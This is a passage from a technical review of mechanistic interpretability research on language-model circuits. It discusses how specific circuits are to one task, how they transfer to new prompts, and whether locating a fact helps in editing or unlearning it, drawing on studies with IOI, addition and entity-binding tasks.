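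The case for one mechanism is also incomplete. Transfer shows that circuits give the same answers on the tested prompts, but they could reach those answers in different ways. The authors accept that their results do not establish whether the model contains several independent pathways, and say that finding out would require ablating multiple circuits. Finding only one circuit does not show that there is only one mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks that a model handles by different mechanisms, existing search methods returned a single circuit.

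The two papers also seem to disagree about whether there is a common core, but they use different definitions. Chen and colleagues require an edge to appear in all 20 circuits, while the other study's successful core requires only three of five conditions. Its strict core performs badly as well. Several other differences could also contribute:

- **The search.** Chen and colleagues penalise overlap, so their search actively looks for alternatives. The other study repeats the same search without trying to make the circuits different.
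- **The criterion.** Their main method rewards performance on the task, while ACDC tries to preserve the model's full output distribution. The Edge Pruning results show how much this can matter.
- **The ablation.** Chen and colleagues set removed edges to zero, while the Pythia study uses values from contrasting prompts. These supply background information that the circuit no longer has to produce.
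- **The measure of accuracy.** An IOI circuit only has to prefer one name to another, so guessing gives 50%. A copying circuit has to rank the target above the whole vocabulary, which leaves much less room for shortcuts.
- **The task and model.** One study's main experiments use IOI in GPT-2 Small, and the other's use copying in Pythia models.

Of these explanations, the definition of the core and the search criterion have the best support, because changing either one substantially changed the result within a single study. A direct comparison would require applying the three-of-five rule to repeated IOI searches, with the same loss and ablation as in the Pythia study.

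## Whether a circuit belongs to one task

A component such as GPT-2's first MLP block can be necessary for a task because the model needs it for every task. Tests of necessity and faithfulness don't reveal this, because they measure performance on only one task. To find out whether a circuit is specific to that task, a researcher also has to compare it with the circuits for other tasks.

### Consistency and specificity

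Li and Subramani define two properties that the usual tests leave out. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of its task. Averaged scores would hide differences between prompts, so for each of $n$ prompts they form a separate circuit $C_i$ from the $K$% of parts with the highest scores. The task circuit $S_P$ consists of all parts that appear in at least a fraction $P$ of these circuits. Reuse is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers:

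$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If each prompt's circuit has 20 parts, and on average 15 of them belong to the task circuit, reuse is 75%.

A circuit is specific if ablating it hurts its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, and let $T$ be the number of tasks. The specificity gap of task $A$ is

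$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit cuts a model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 15%, and removing another task's circuit cuts it to 20% on average. The drops are 80 and 75 points, a difference of 5 points. The addition circuit would easily pass a necessity test, even though removing a circuit for an unrelated task hurts addition almost as much.

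### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani measured both properties on two-digit addition, true-or-false logic expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour (CopyColors), and the easy and hard science questions of the ARC benchmark. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task, they found circuits on 1,000 prompts and tested ablations on 200 others. They used both EAP-IG and RelP to score heads and MLP blocks, and then to score single MLP neurons.

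They also ablated random sets of parts from outside each task circuit, matched to it in size and types of part. They measured necessity by subtracting the accuracy after ablating the circuit from the accuracy after ablating the random set, then dividing the difference by the intact model's accuracy. The table gives results for $K$ = 10% and $P$ = 50%, with ablated activations set to zero.

| Parts | Scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
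|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of neurons are specific to one task but hardly consistent, and the reverse is true of circuits of whole components. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern. The gaps were then 1.6 and 6.9 points for components, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

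Some of the overlap between circuits comes from the size of the units. If two prompts use different neurons in the same MLP block, their circuits share a component but no neurons. Superposition may add to the overlap, because one block can carry features for many unrelated tasks.

The near-zero gap for EAP-IG is less surprising given what its circuits contain. In Gemma 2 2B, the average circuit for a single prompt contained between 20 and 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, depending on the task, and at most four attention heads. Removing any task's circuit therefore removes most of the MLP blocks, which probably leaves the model unable to do any of the tasks. The random sets also can't match these circuits by component type, because too few MLP blocks remain outside them. The necessity of 0.56 therefore probably comes partly from comparing the loss of MLP blocks with the loss of attention heads.

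The RelP circuits avoid much of this problem, but ablating them did only slightly more damage than ablating random sets. Their gap also varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. It was about 13 points in the two Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three. There is good evidence that component circuits found by these two methods don't isolate what is specific to a task, but much weaker evidence that no component circuit could.

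The low consistency of neuron circuits may partly reflect their size. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, so the top 10% for a single prompt is more than 22,000 neurons. Many of these probably matter very little, and they could change from prompt to prompt while a small, important group stays the same. Reuse was much lower for neurons than for components at every circuit size tested, but even the smallest circuits, at 1%, contain over 2,000 neurons. The few neurons that do recur matter a lot, since ablating them lowered the models' accuracy by about half compared with ablating random neurons.

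The evidence that neuron circuits are specific is stronger. Their sizes differ widely, but size alone doesn't explain how much damage ablating them does. In Gemma 2 2B, the smallest circuit is the one for the hard ARC questions, with only about 170 neurons. Ablating it removed more than half of the model's accuracy on those questions, while ablating a larger circuit from another task removed less than a third on average.

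### What the tasks share

Li and Subramani looked for task-specific effects by splitting each pair of component circuits into the parts they share and the parts that belong to only one. They used strict task circuits, which contain only parts that appear for every prompt. For five of the six tasks, ablating the shared parts did the most damage, and ablating the parts exclusive to a task hurt the other tasks about as much as it hurt that task, or more.

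Addition was the exception. Ablating the parts exclusive to it removed 95% of the models' accuracy on addition and 25% of their accuracy on the other tasks. Component circuits can therefore be specific to one task, at least when that task is as unlike the others as arithmetic.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head, in layer 4, directed about 76% of its attention at the marker that opens every text, which carries little information. Another, in layer 15, directed a large share of its attention at the words that mattered for the task, such as the digits in addition (34%) and the names in IOI (47%). A head that finds the relevant words in any prompt could well be necessary for IOI, but it would not explain how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John".

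In Gemma 2 2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tested features from sparse autoencoders, the features were about as specific to a task as neurons but far less stable from prompt to prompt than components. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for features, 9.4% for neurons and over 90% for components. The feature circuits were about a tenth of the size of the neuron circuits, which makes them easier to study, but they were not much more stable.

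A circuit built only from features that recur across prompts can omit the part of the computation that the researcher wanted to explain. In IOI, ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left the model's accuracy at 100%. When the researchers instead ablated the top features for each prompt separately, the log-probability of the right name fell by at least 12, which makes the name over 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

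### Disagreement between scoring methods

Component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task in the same model had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the scoring method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

This comparison partly reflects EAP-IG's strong tendency to select MLP blocks, which makes its circuits for different tasks look alike. RelP circuits for different tasks overlapped less. At the level of neurons, the task affected the circuit more than the method did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.16, while circuits for different tasks shared almost no neurons, except those for the two sets of ARC questions.

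The methods also differ in the direction of patching, not only in their gradient rules. Li and Subramani's EAP-IG scores average gradients over points between the original and contrasting prompts, while their RelP scores use the gradient at the contrasting prompt alone and estimate the effect of restoring the original activation. The two directions can detect different parts when a model has parallel paths or needs several parts to work together, so some of the disagreement may come from the direction. Whatever the cause, a claim that a head belongs to a task's circuit is fairly weak if it rests on one scoring method.

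### Shared parts and shared algorithms

Earlier researchers had welcomed overlap between circuits. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) wanted to answer the criticism that a circuit explains only the task on which researchers found it. They argue that if a model handled every task differently, the circuits for all its tasks would be no easier to understand than the whole model.

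"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" compared indirect object identification (IOI) with the Colored Objects task in GPT-2 Medium. The Colored Objects prompt lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. The paper used path patching between attention heads and kept the top 2% of heads for each task. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) appeared in both.

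The roles of these heads also matched. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and this affects where later heads attend and what they copy to the output. The main difference is in the middle step, where inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name in IOI, while "content gatherer" heads steer them towards the right colour in Colored Objects. When Merullo and colleagues blocked information about the question from reaching the end of the prompt through three content gatherer heads, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give.

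The inhibition heads were active in Colored Objects too, but they spread their signal over all the colours and did not help. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four middle-layer heads to make the circuit behave as it does in IOI, which raised accuracy to 93.7%. Later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit.

Li and Subramani object that tasks may share a part because they use the same algorithm or because every task needs that part. They make the same point about two later studies. By their account, Lan and colleagues (2024) found a common sub-circuit for related sequence-continuation tasks, and Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found overlapping circuits for similar operations on strings of text. Li and Subramani themselves found overlapping circuits even for tasks as different as addition and science questions.

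This objection is strong against the 78% figure alone but weaker against the rest of the evidence from GPT-2 Medium. Much of the overlap in Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits came from MLP blocks, while Merullo and colleagues compared only heads. Merullo and colleagues also point out that GPT-2 Small's circuit for completing a later year shares essentially no heads with its IOI circuit, so head circuits don't always overlap. Most importantly, they used the IOI circuit to correctly predict how a change would affect another task, and a list of parts that every task needs would not have supported that prediction.

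The study of GPT-2 Medium does not include an ablation test on unrelated tasks. If the shared heads implement a procedure for choosing one item from a list, ablating them should damage performance on both IOI and Colored Objects but leave it largely intact on tasks that involve no such choice. This result would show that the heads are specific to a family of tasks. The gap for a single task can miss this, because if half of the comparison tasks use the same procedure, the gap will be small even though the circuit has a clear function.

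Li and Subramani also consider the possibility that low specificity is not a defect. Training may favour procedures that a model can apply to many problems, and models could generalise by reusing them. For example, a model that learns a new task from examples in its prompt probably relies on general methods of finding and combining information. Researchers would then have good reason to study the shared parts for their own sake. But a circuit made mostly of these parts would still not explain what distinguishes one task from another.

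### Locating a fact and editing it

Low specificity matters most to people who want to change a model. If many tasks depend on the same MLP blocks, editing those blocks to change one task may affect the others. Li and Subramani's evidence for this is indirect, because they removed whole parts of the model, while editing methods usually make small changes to weights. Other researchers have tested more directly whether locating a behaviour helps to change it.

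Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For "Paris is located in", they would add random noise to the embeddings of "Paris", so that the model no longer gives "France" a high probability. They then restored the original MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers and calculated the fraction of the lost probability that returned:

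$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If the probability of "France" is 0.9 originally, 0.1 with noise and 0.5 after restoring the layers, the tracing effect is 0.5.

Next, they edited each fact at nine different layers with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in an MLP block to make the model give a chosen false answer. If location mattered, edits should have worked best where the tracing effect was large. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

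Part of the reason may be that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the tracing effect to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other aims, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points. The result is therefore quite robust for short factual prompts.

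An edit at one layer may override information that other layers contribute, since all layers write to the same residual stream. Causal tracing measures where information about a fact passes through the model in a normal run, but an editor needs to know where a change would have the most effect. The tracing results may therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to editing.

A successful edit also need not show where the model normally produces a behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, demonstrated this with truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model. Following an existing method, they trained simple classifiers to distinguish true answers from false ones using the output of each of the model's 1,024 heads, then selected the 16 heads whose classifiers did best. Adding a fixed vector to their outputs made the model's answers more truthful,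 while doing the same to random heads worked much worse. This difference looks like strong evidence that the 16 heads are special.

The selected heads' advantage mostly disappeared when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads worked about as well as training across all heads, but so, often, did editing 16 random heads. Editing a single head matched this performance for five of the 24 heads they tried, and the classifiers had not done well on any of the five. An optimised edit can add a signal that later layers respond to, whether or not the head carried that signal before. The selected heads did keep a slight advantage when the model had to choose among fixed answers, so they may still have a special role in representing the truth.

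### Location and lasting removal

Hase and colleagues, like Wang and Veitch, judged edits by the answers the model gave afterwards. Location may matter more when the aim is to remove information so that nobody can recover it.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this by editing facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared two ways of choosing which parts to retrain, keeping the number of retrained parameters the same. One ranked parts by their effect on the output, using causal tracing or attribution patching. The other selected the MLP layers where the model looks up the fact. For the athletes, these were the layers at which a classifier trained on the activations suddenly became much better at identifying the sport.

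Editing the parts with the largest effects on the output was often no better than retraining the whole model. Editing the lookup layers made the old answers harder to recover, both with multiple-choice questions and by retraining the model on half of the edited facts and testing it on the other half. Guo and colleagues had expected this, because ranking parts by their effect on the output tends to favour later parts that extract the answer and format it. Changing those parts can leave the fact accessible in other ways. The results suggest that knowing where to edit can help if the researcher knows what the parts do, though Guo and colleagues chose the lookup layers by hand for one well-studied kind of knowledge.

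In all of these studies, the true location was unknown, so a failed edit could mean either that location doesn't matter or that the researchers had the wrong one. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by choosing in advance where models would store some information. They continued training two models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text about 1,200 fictional people in six groups. Text about each group could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

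They then used three existing methods to make the models forget personal details of people in three of the groups. They measured precision as the probability that a weight storing the information would show more sign of being targeted than a weight elsewhere, so targeting weights at random would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, although the model's outputs suggested that it had forgotten them well. A simple method that was given the locations of the right weights scored 0.915. After further training on other people's details, the model edited with this method also leaked the fewest of the supposedly forgotten addresses. For numerical details, the best existing method resisted this further training equally well.

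This is some evidence that knowing where information is truly located helps to remove it lastingly, but the informed method also used a different training objective, which may account for part of its advantage. The low precision of the other methods is little evidence about circuits in ordinary models, because Boglioni and colleagues scattered the information over random individual weights, and no set of heads or MLP blocks could have matched its location. They accept that ordinary models may not store memories in one place, and suggest confining sensitive information to chosen weights during training to avoid having to search for it later.

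## From one set of prompts to other wordings and domains

A task such as IOI covers far more prompts than any study uses. Researchers look for the task's circuit using prompts built from a few templates, then often present it as how the model does the task. That is justified only if the model uses the same parts for other wordings, longer lists and different subject matter. Experiments that change the prompts give mixed results, and it is sometimes hard to tell whether the model is using different parts or the measurement has changed.

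### How one circuit can contain two mechanisms

Circuit searches usually average each edge's score over all prompts. Suppose a model uses one group of edges, A, on half of the prompts and another group, B, on the other half. If each edge scores 1 on the prompts where the model uses it and 0 on the rest, every edge in A and B averages 0.5. If no other edge averages more than 0.1, the search selects both groups. The resulting circuit works on every prompt, so its faithfulness score doesn't show that it contains two mechanisms.

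Averaging scores across prompts can leave a rare mechanism out of the circuit. If the mechanism's edges score 1 on 5% of the prompts and 0 on the rest, they average 0.05 and can rank below edges that contribute a little to every prompt. A circuit without the mechanism could fail completely on that 5% and still have an overall faithfulness of 0.95.

Rai and colleagues built mixed datasets to see what a circuit search would return. One dataset combined two-number addition with entity binding, in which a prompt says which box each object is in and then asks what one of the boxes contains. They ran EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B with 600 prompts from one task, 600 from the other, or 300 from each, and kept the top 5% of edges each time.

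| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits are almost useless on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone. The mixed circuit is close to a union of parts of the other two. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

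The mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges but scores the same on addition. More than half of the addition circuit was therefore unnecessary for its score, which left room for a second mechanism. 5% of Llama's roughly one million edges is about 50,000, and a much smaller circuit might not have had room for both tasks.

The result held for all ten pairs of tasks that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG in three models. No mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. They also measured each edge's effect by direct ablation for one pair in GPT-2 Small and got similar results. But when they used plain EAP on the mixture of addition and entity binding, the circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding. So a search can merge two mechanisms or mostly drop one of them, and a researcher who starts with unlabelled prompts won't know which has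 happened.

### Testing circuits on variants of the same task

Rai and colleagues next looked for different mechanisms within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition and sequence completion (continuing a list of names that appeared earlier in the prompt). The variants differ in complexity (for example, the number of boxes), syntax (for example, the order of the names) or domain (for example, letters instead of names). They compared only variants that differed in one of these respects.

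For each variant, they found a circuit with EAP-IG on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. If $f(C, D)$ is the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on prompts $D$, the shortfall when the circuit for variant $i$ is used on variant $j$ is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

The researchers compared each transferred circuit with the circuit found on variant $j$ itself, to account for some variants being harder to explain than others. To estimate the noise, they repeatedly resampled each variant's test prompts and recorded how far apart two scores for the same circuit could be. A transfer failed if the transferred circuit's score fell short by more than this noise threshold, which had a median of 5.6 percentage points.

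They tested 136 pairs in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out tasks that a model could not do reliably.

| Task | Variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 7 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 17 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer in both directions. However, of the 136 pairs, 101 come from entity binding and only ten come from GPT-2 Small, so the totals mostly reflect one task in two models.

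The largest failure that Rai and colleagues highlight comes from eight variants of entity binding in Qwen. Each prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes, and the variants differ only in which item of the list the question is about. On questions about the eighth item, the circuit found on such questions scores 0.93, while the circuit for the first item scores 0.27. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-item circuit's score on its own questions, but its full results give 0.80 for that.)

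Rai and colleagues describe transfer as weakening with distance along the list. The last item also seems to be a special case. The first-item circuit scores 0.89 on questions about the second item and 0.68 on the seventh, then drops to 0.27 on the eighth. All three entity-binding pairs that fail in both directions also involve the eighth item. Perhaps the model can find the last item partly by its closeness to the question, a cue that would not help it find the others.

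### What a one-way transfer means

The first and eighth items form a one-way pair. The eighth-item circuit scores 1.22 on questions about the first item, compared with 0.80 for the first-item circuit. Rai and colleagues suggest that in such pairs one mechanism may include the other, or the two may be distinct but overlap. Unlike in the word-frequency study, circuit size can't explain the difference, because every circuit for a given model has the same number of edges here.

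The search can also produce a one-way pair by finding a poor circuit. Qwen's circuit for lists of three objects scores only 0.41 on its own prompts, while the circuits for the six other list lengths score between 0.82 and 1.55 on them. The three-object circuit also does poorly on all six other lengths. This adds six one-way pairs, but most likely EAP-IG just missed important edges for this one length.

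The criterion also doesn't penalize overshooting, so a circuit that scores 1.55 counts as transferring even though it matches the model much less closely than one that scores 0.9. It also treats small and large shortfalls alike. In the addition task, no circuit fell more than about 3 points short on another variant, but two pairs still count as one-way because the noise is so low.

The 86 one-way pairs are therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms. The seven pairs that fail in both directions are better evidence, because a single poor circuit would fail in only one direction. But in three of the seven, the smaller shortfall exceeds the noise threshold by 2 points or less, and the threshold leaves out the variation from repeating the search. The overlaps between circuits give some idea of the size of that variation. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts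 have an overlap of 0.58. The median for one-way pairs is barely lower, at 0.55, while the seven pairs have overlaps of 0.30 to 0.48.

### Changes of domain

Only five of the 136 pairs test a change of domain. In the table, "own" is the circuit found on the prompts in question, and "other" is the circuit found on the pair's other variant.

| Variants | Model | First variant, own / other | Second variant, own / other |
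|---|---|---|---|
| IOI with names; with letters | GPT-2 Small | 0.73 / 0.60 | 0.83 / 0.56 |
| IOI with names; with letters | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.78 |
| IOI with names; with letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 / 0.66 | 0.84 / 0.76 |
| Boxes with letters; with colours | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.83 / 0.73 |
| Sums in symbols; in words | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 1.00 |

Circuits fail to transfer between prompts with names and prompts with letters, in both directions and in all three models. This is the test's most consistent result, and in GPT-2 Small it also holds when the researchers find the circuits by direct ablation. The other two changes to the prompts make little difference. The circuit found on sums written as "10 + 50 =" works as well on sums phrased in words as the circuit found on those worded sums.

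The IOI variant changes more than the domain. Its prompts call the people "Person X" and "Person Y" and end with the word "Person". Each letter follows the same word, so the model could find the candidates by looking up what came after "Person" earlier in the prompt. It couldn't do this with ordinary names. The failure may come from this new pattern rather than from the switch to letters.

The transferred IOI circuits still score between 0.56 and 0.79, so much of the mechanism seems to carry over. All five pairs replace labels or rephrase a sum within a template, so they provide almost no evidence about larger changes of domain, such as from invented sentences about shops to medical notes.

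### Grouping the prompts first

If one dataset can contain several mechanisms, researchers could sort the prompts before searching for circuits. Rai and colleagues call this data-driven circuit discovery. Their version works as follows:

1. Compute a separate set of edge scores for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the attribution mass.
3. Compress these lists of marked edges to 20 numbers per prompt, and use a standard clustering method to group prompts with similar numbers.
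4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

In all three models, every group the procedure formed contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in both directions, it put all of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts into groups dominated by one variant, compared with the 50% expected from random grouping.

Prompts that look different could have different attribution patterns even if the model handles them in the same way, so separating them isn't enough unless their circuits also behave differently. The circuits from different groups clearly worked on different variants for four of the seven pairs, compared with two of the seven for random groups. For pairs with one-way or two-way transfer, the grouping was not consistently better than random groups.

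The results within tasks also depend on knowing the number of prompt variants, which a researcher would not normally know. When the method set the number of groups itself, it produced a median of ten where there were only two or three variants, so Rai and colleagues supplied the true number. Any errors in the attribution scores carry over into the grouping, and they leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right given how little the method detects beyond the clearest cases.

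### Circuits for single prompts

Sorting prompts is easier with a reliable circuit for each one. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace such circuits with a method called ACC++, which needs only one run of the model and no contrasting prompt. It explains why each attention head attends where it does:

1. Pick a head and the two tokens it connects. The weight that the head gives to this pair depends on its query-key matrix, which compares the vectors of the two tokens.
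2. Split the matrix into pairs of directions by singular value decomposition. Each direction is a channel through which an earlier part of the model can affect the head's attention.
3. Treat what each earlier part writes along each direction as a candidate signal, and rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight.
4. Remove the top candidates from the calculation one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that enter the circuit.
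5. Repeat for the heads that sent those signals, working back towards the input.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for IOI prompts in 15 wordings, with the correct name either first ("Mary and John ... John gave") or second ("John and Mary ... John gave"). They grouped circuits that had many signals in common. GPT-2 Small's circuits split cleanly by whether the correct name came first or second, with no clear grouping by wording. Circuits in Pythia-160M, a similarly small model, formed many smaller groups that followed the wording.

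In GPT-2 Small, the same Name Mover Head copies the answer whether the right name comes first or second, but it receives very different signals in the two cases. When the right name comes second, four heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, the signals relate to more general patterns of repetition and parallel structure. A list of heads would not show this difference, because the same head copies the answer in both cases.

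The transfer test, which used ablation instead of tracing, also showed a difference between the role orders. The GPT-2 Small circuit for prompts with the right name first scores 0.52 on prompts with the other order, far below the 0.85 of the circuit found on those prompts. In the opposite direction, the scores are nearly equal (0.55 and 0.59). There is therefore quite strong evidence that role order matters in this model, since it comes from two methods with little in common. The verbal descriptions of the signals are less certain, because only 63% of the GPT-2 Small signals had a description that passed a statistical test, and a language model both wrote and judged the descriptions.

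The researchers also translated the prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in the multilingual model mGPT. The model reused the same components across languages. The circuits grouped first by role order and then by language. More closely related languages shared more signals, and circuit distance correlated with two measures of linguistic distance at 0.83 and 0.88. These correlations come from only six pairs of languages, so they are suggestive at best. Still, the results show how a claim of shared components can be true while the information those components pass on changes.

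### Token positions

A new wording also moves the important words to other positions in the prompt. Most automated searches ignore position. They add up an edge's scores over all tokens, then include the edge at every position or at none. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two resulting errors. An edge that scores +5 at one token and −5 at another totals 0 and drops out. An edge that scores 0.5 at each of 15 tokens totals 7.5 and outranks one that scores 5 at the single token where it matters.

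For IOI in GPT-2 Small, combining scores in a way that let them cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Rankings made in the same way from different samples of prompts differed by only 3.9%. For the other error, which favours edges with many small effects, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Haklay and colleagues score each edge separately at each position and add edges for the attention between positions. On a task where the model must complete a sentence with a later year, their circuits were as faithful as ordinary circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this reduction is automatic, because an ordinary circuit has to include each of its edges at every token, even where the edge has no effect.

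When prompts differ in length, the fifth token may be a name in one and a verb in another. One method handles this by dividing each prompt into labelled spans and adding up the scores within each span. For example, "war" and "Black Plague" can both be labelled as the subject in sentences about how long something lasted. A language model can write and apply the labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels.

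The method requires the spans to appear in the same order in every prompt, so it cannot combine prompts that order the same roles differently. Haklay and colleagues tested their circuits on new prompts from the same datasets, so they did not test transfer to other wordings. Position-aware circuits could transfer less well, because a circuit limited to certain spans cannot use a word in a span that was absent during the search.

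### The IOI circuit on prompts that its algorithm cannot solve

The hand-built IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small has this limitation because Wang and colleagues specified it by token position. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests the circuit on prompts that its proposed algorithm cannot solve. The DoubleIO prompts add "Mary was happy" before the final sentence, so both names are repeated and an algorithm that discards repeated names has none left to output. The TripleIO prompts add another sentence that mentions Mary.

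| Prompts | Logit difference, circuit | Logit difference, full model | Circuit as a share of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.12 | 3.48 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.72 | 2.12 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 3.17 | 1.23 | 259% |

The full model still prefers the right name, though by a smaller margin each time. The circuit does about as well as before and far outperforms the model on TripleIO. Someone who looked only at the circuit's answers would conclude that it generalises extremely well.

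Nainani and colleagues traced this success to the ablation. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path through the heads that detect repetition. The ablation replaces activations on all other paths, including those from the repeated "Mary", with averages. The circuit therefore detects that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, so it suppresses "John" and outputs "Mary". In the full model, one of the S-Inhibition Heads divides its attention between the two repeated names, while in the circuit it attends mainly to "John". The researchers call this effect S2 Hacking, after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject, "John".

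There is still good evidence that the circuit's heads matter beyond the original prompts. Most of them attended to their usual tokens almost as strongly on the new prompts. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on DoubleIO and TripleIO, they recovered every component of the original circuit, with edge overlaps of 92% and 85%. The only additions were edges from the extra tokens.

The explanation given for the circuit does worse. If the model discarded repeated names, it would not favour "Mary" on DoubleIO, yet its logit difference corresponds to a probability of about 89% for "Mary" when the choice is between the two names. The model must therefore use more than the stated rule. The rule is partly right, because the model's preference for "Mary" falls each time the prompt repeats her name. A graded version, in which repetition lowers a name's score without excluding it, would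 fit the results better, but it would need to explain why two mentions of "John" lower that name's score more than three mentions of "Mary" lower hers.

Circuit papers often claim both that certain heads are involved in a behaviour and that those heads carry out a particular algorithm. In this case, results on new prompts supported the first claim but contradicted the second.

### Whether a stable circuit predicts generalisation

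Some researchers use changes in a circuit to learn about the model's abilities. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes that a model which applies one procedure throughout a task should generalise better than one that switches between procedures. To measure this, Sun divides a task into subtasks and gives every edge a score $c_s(e)$ for each subtask $s$, the average change in performance when that edge is ablated. No edge is left out, so there is no circuit size to choose. The stability of the model over a set of subtasks is

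$$\mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\left[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the edge scores for two subtasks drawn at random. It equals 1 if the edges have the same order of importance in every subtask. If there are several ways to divide the task, the lowest value counts.

Sun tested Gemma 2 2B on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 subtasks. Linking subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families, which mostly follow the relative lengths of the two numbers. For example, sums with a longer first number belong to a different family from sums with a longer second number. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks form a single family, so they seem to share some important parts.

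Sun tested Gemma on 1,000 problems per subtask and found that it did better when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20%. A model that had learned that order doesn't matter in addition should do equally well whether a five-digit number comes before or after a two-digit one. Accuracy therefore changes along with the circuit, which is some evidence for the proposal. But this is a correlation in one model, and a longer second number could make the problem harder for reasons that also change the edge scores.

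The transfer experiments show that a model can generalise well with different circuits. All three models complete IOI prompts correctly at least 98% of the time with ordinary names and with letters, although the circuits for the two versions fail to transfer in either direction. Qwen also correctly answers at least 96% of the questions about the first, fourth and seventh items of an eight-item list, even though its edge overlaps fall as the items get further apart. An unstable circuit is a reason to test the model's accuracy, but it doesn't reliably indicate what that accuracy is.

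### Finding out why a circuit fails on new prompts

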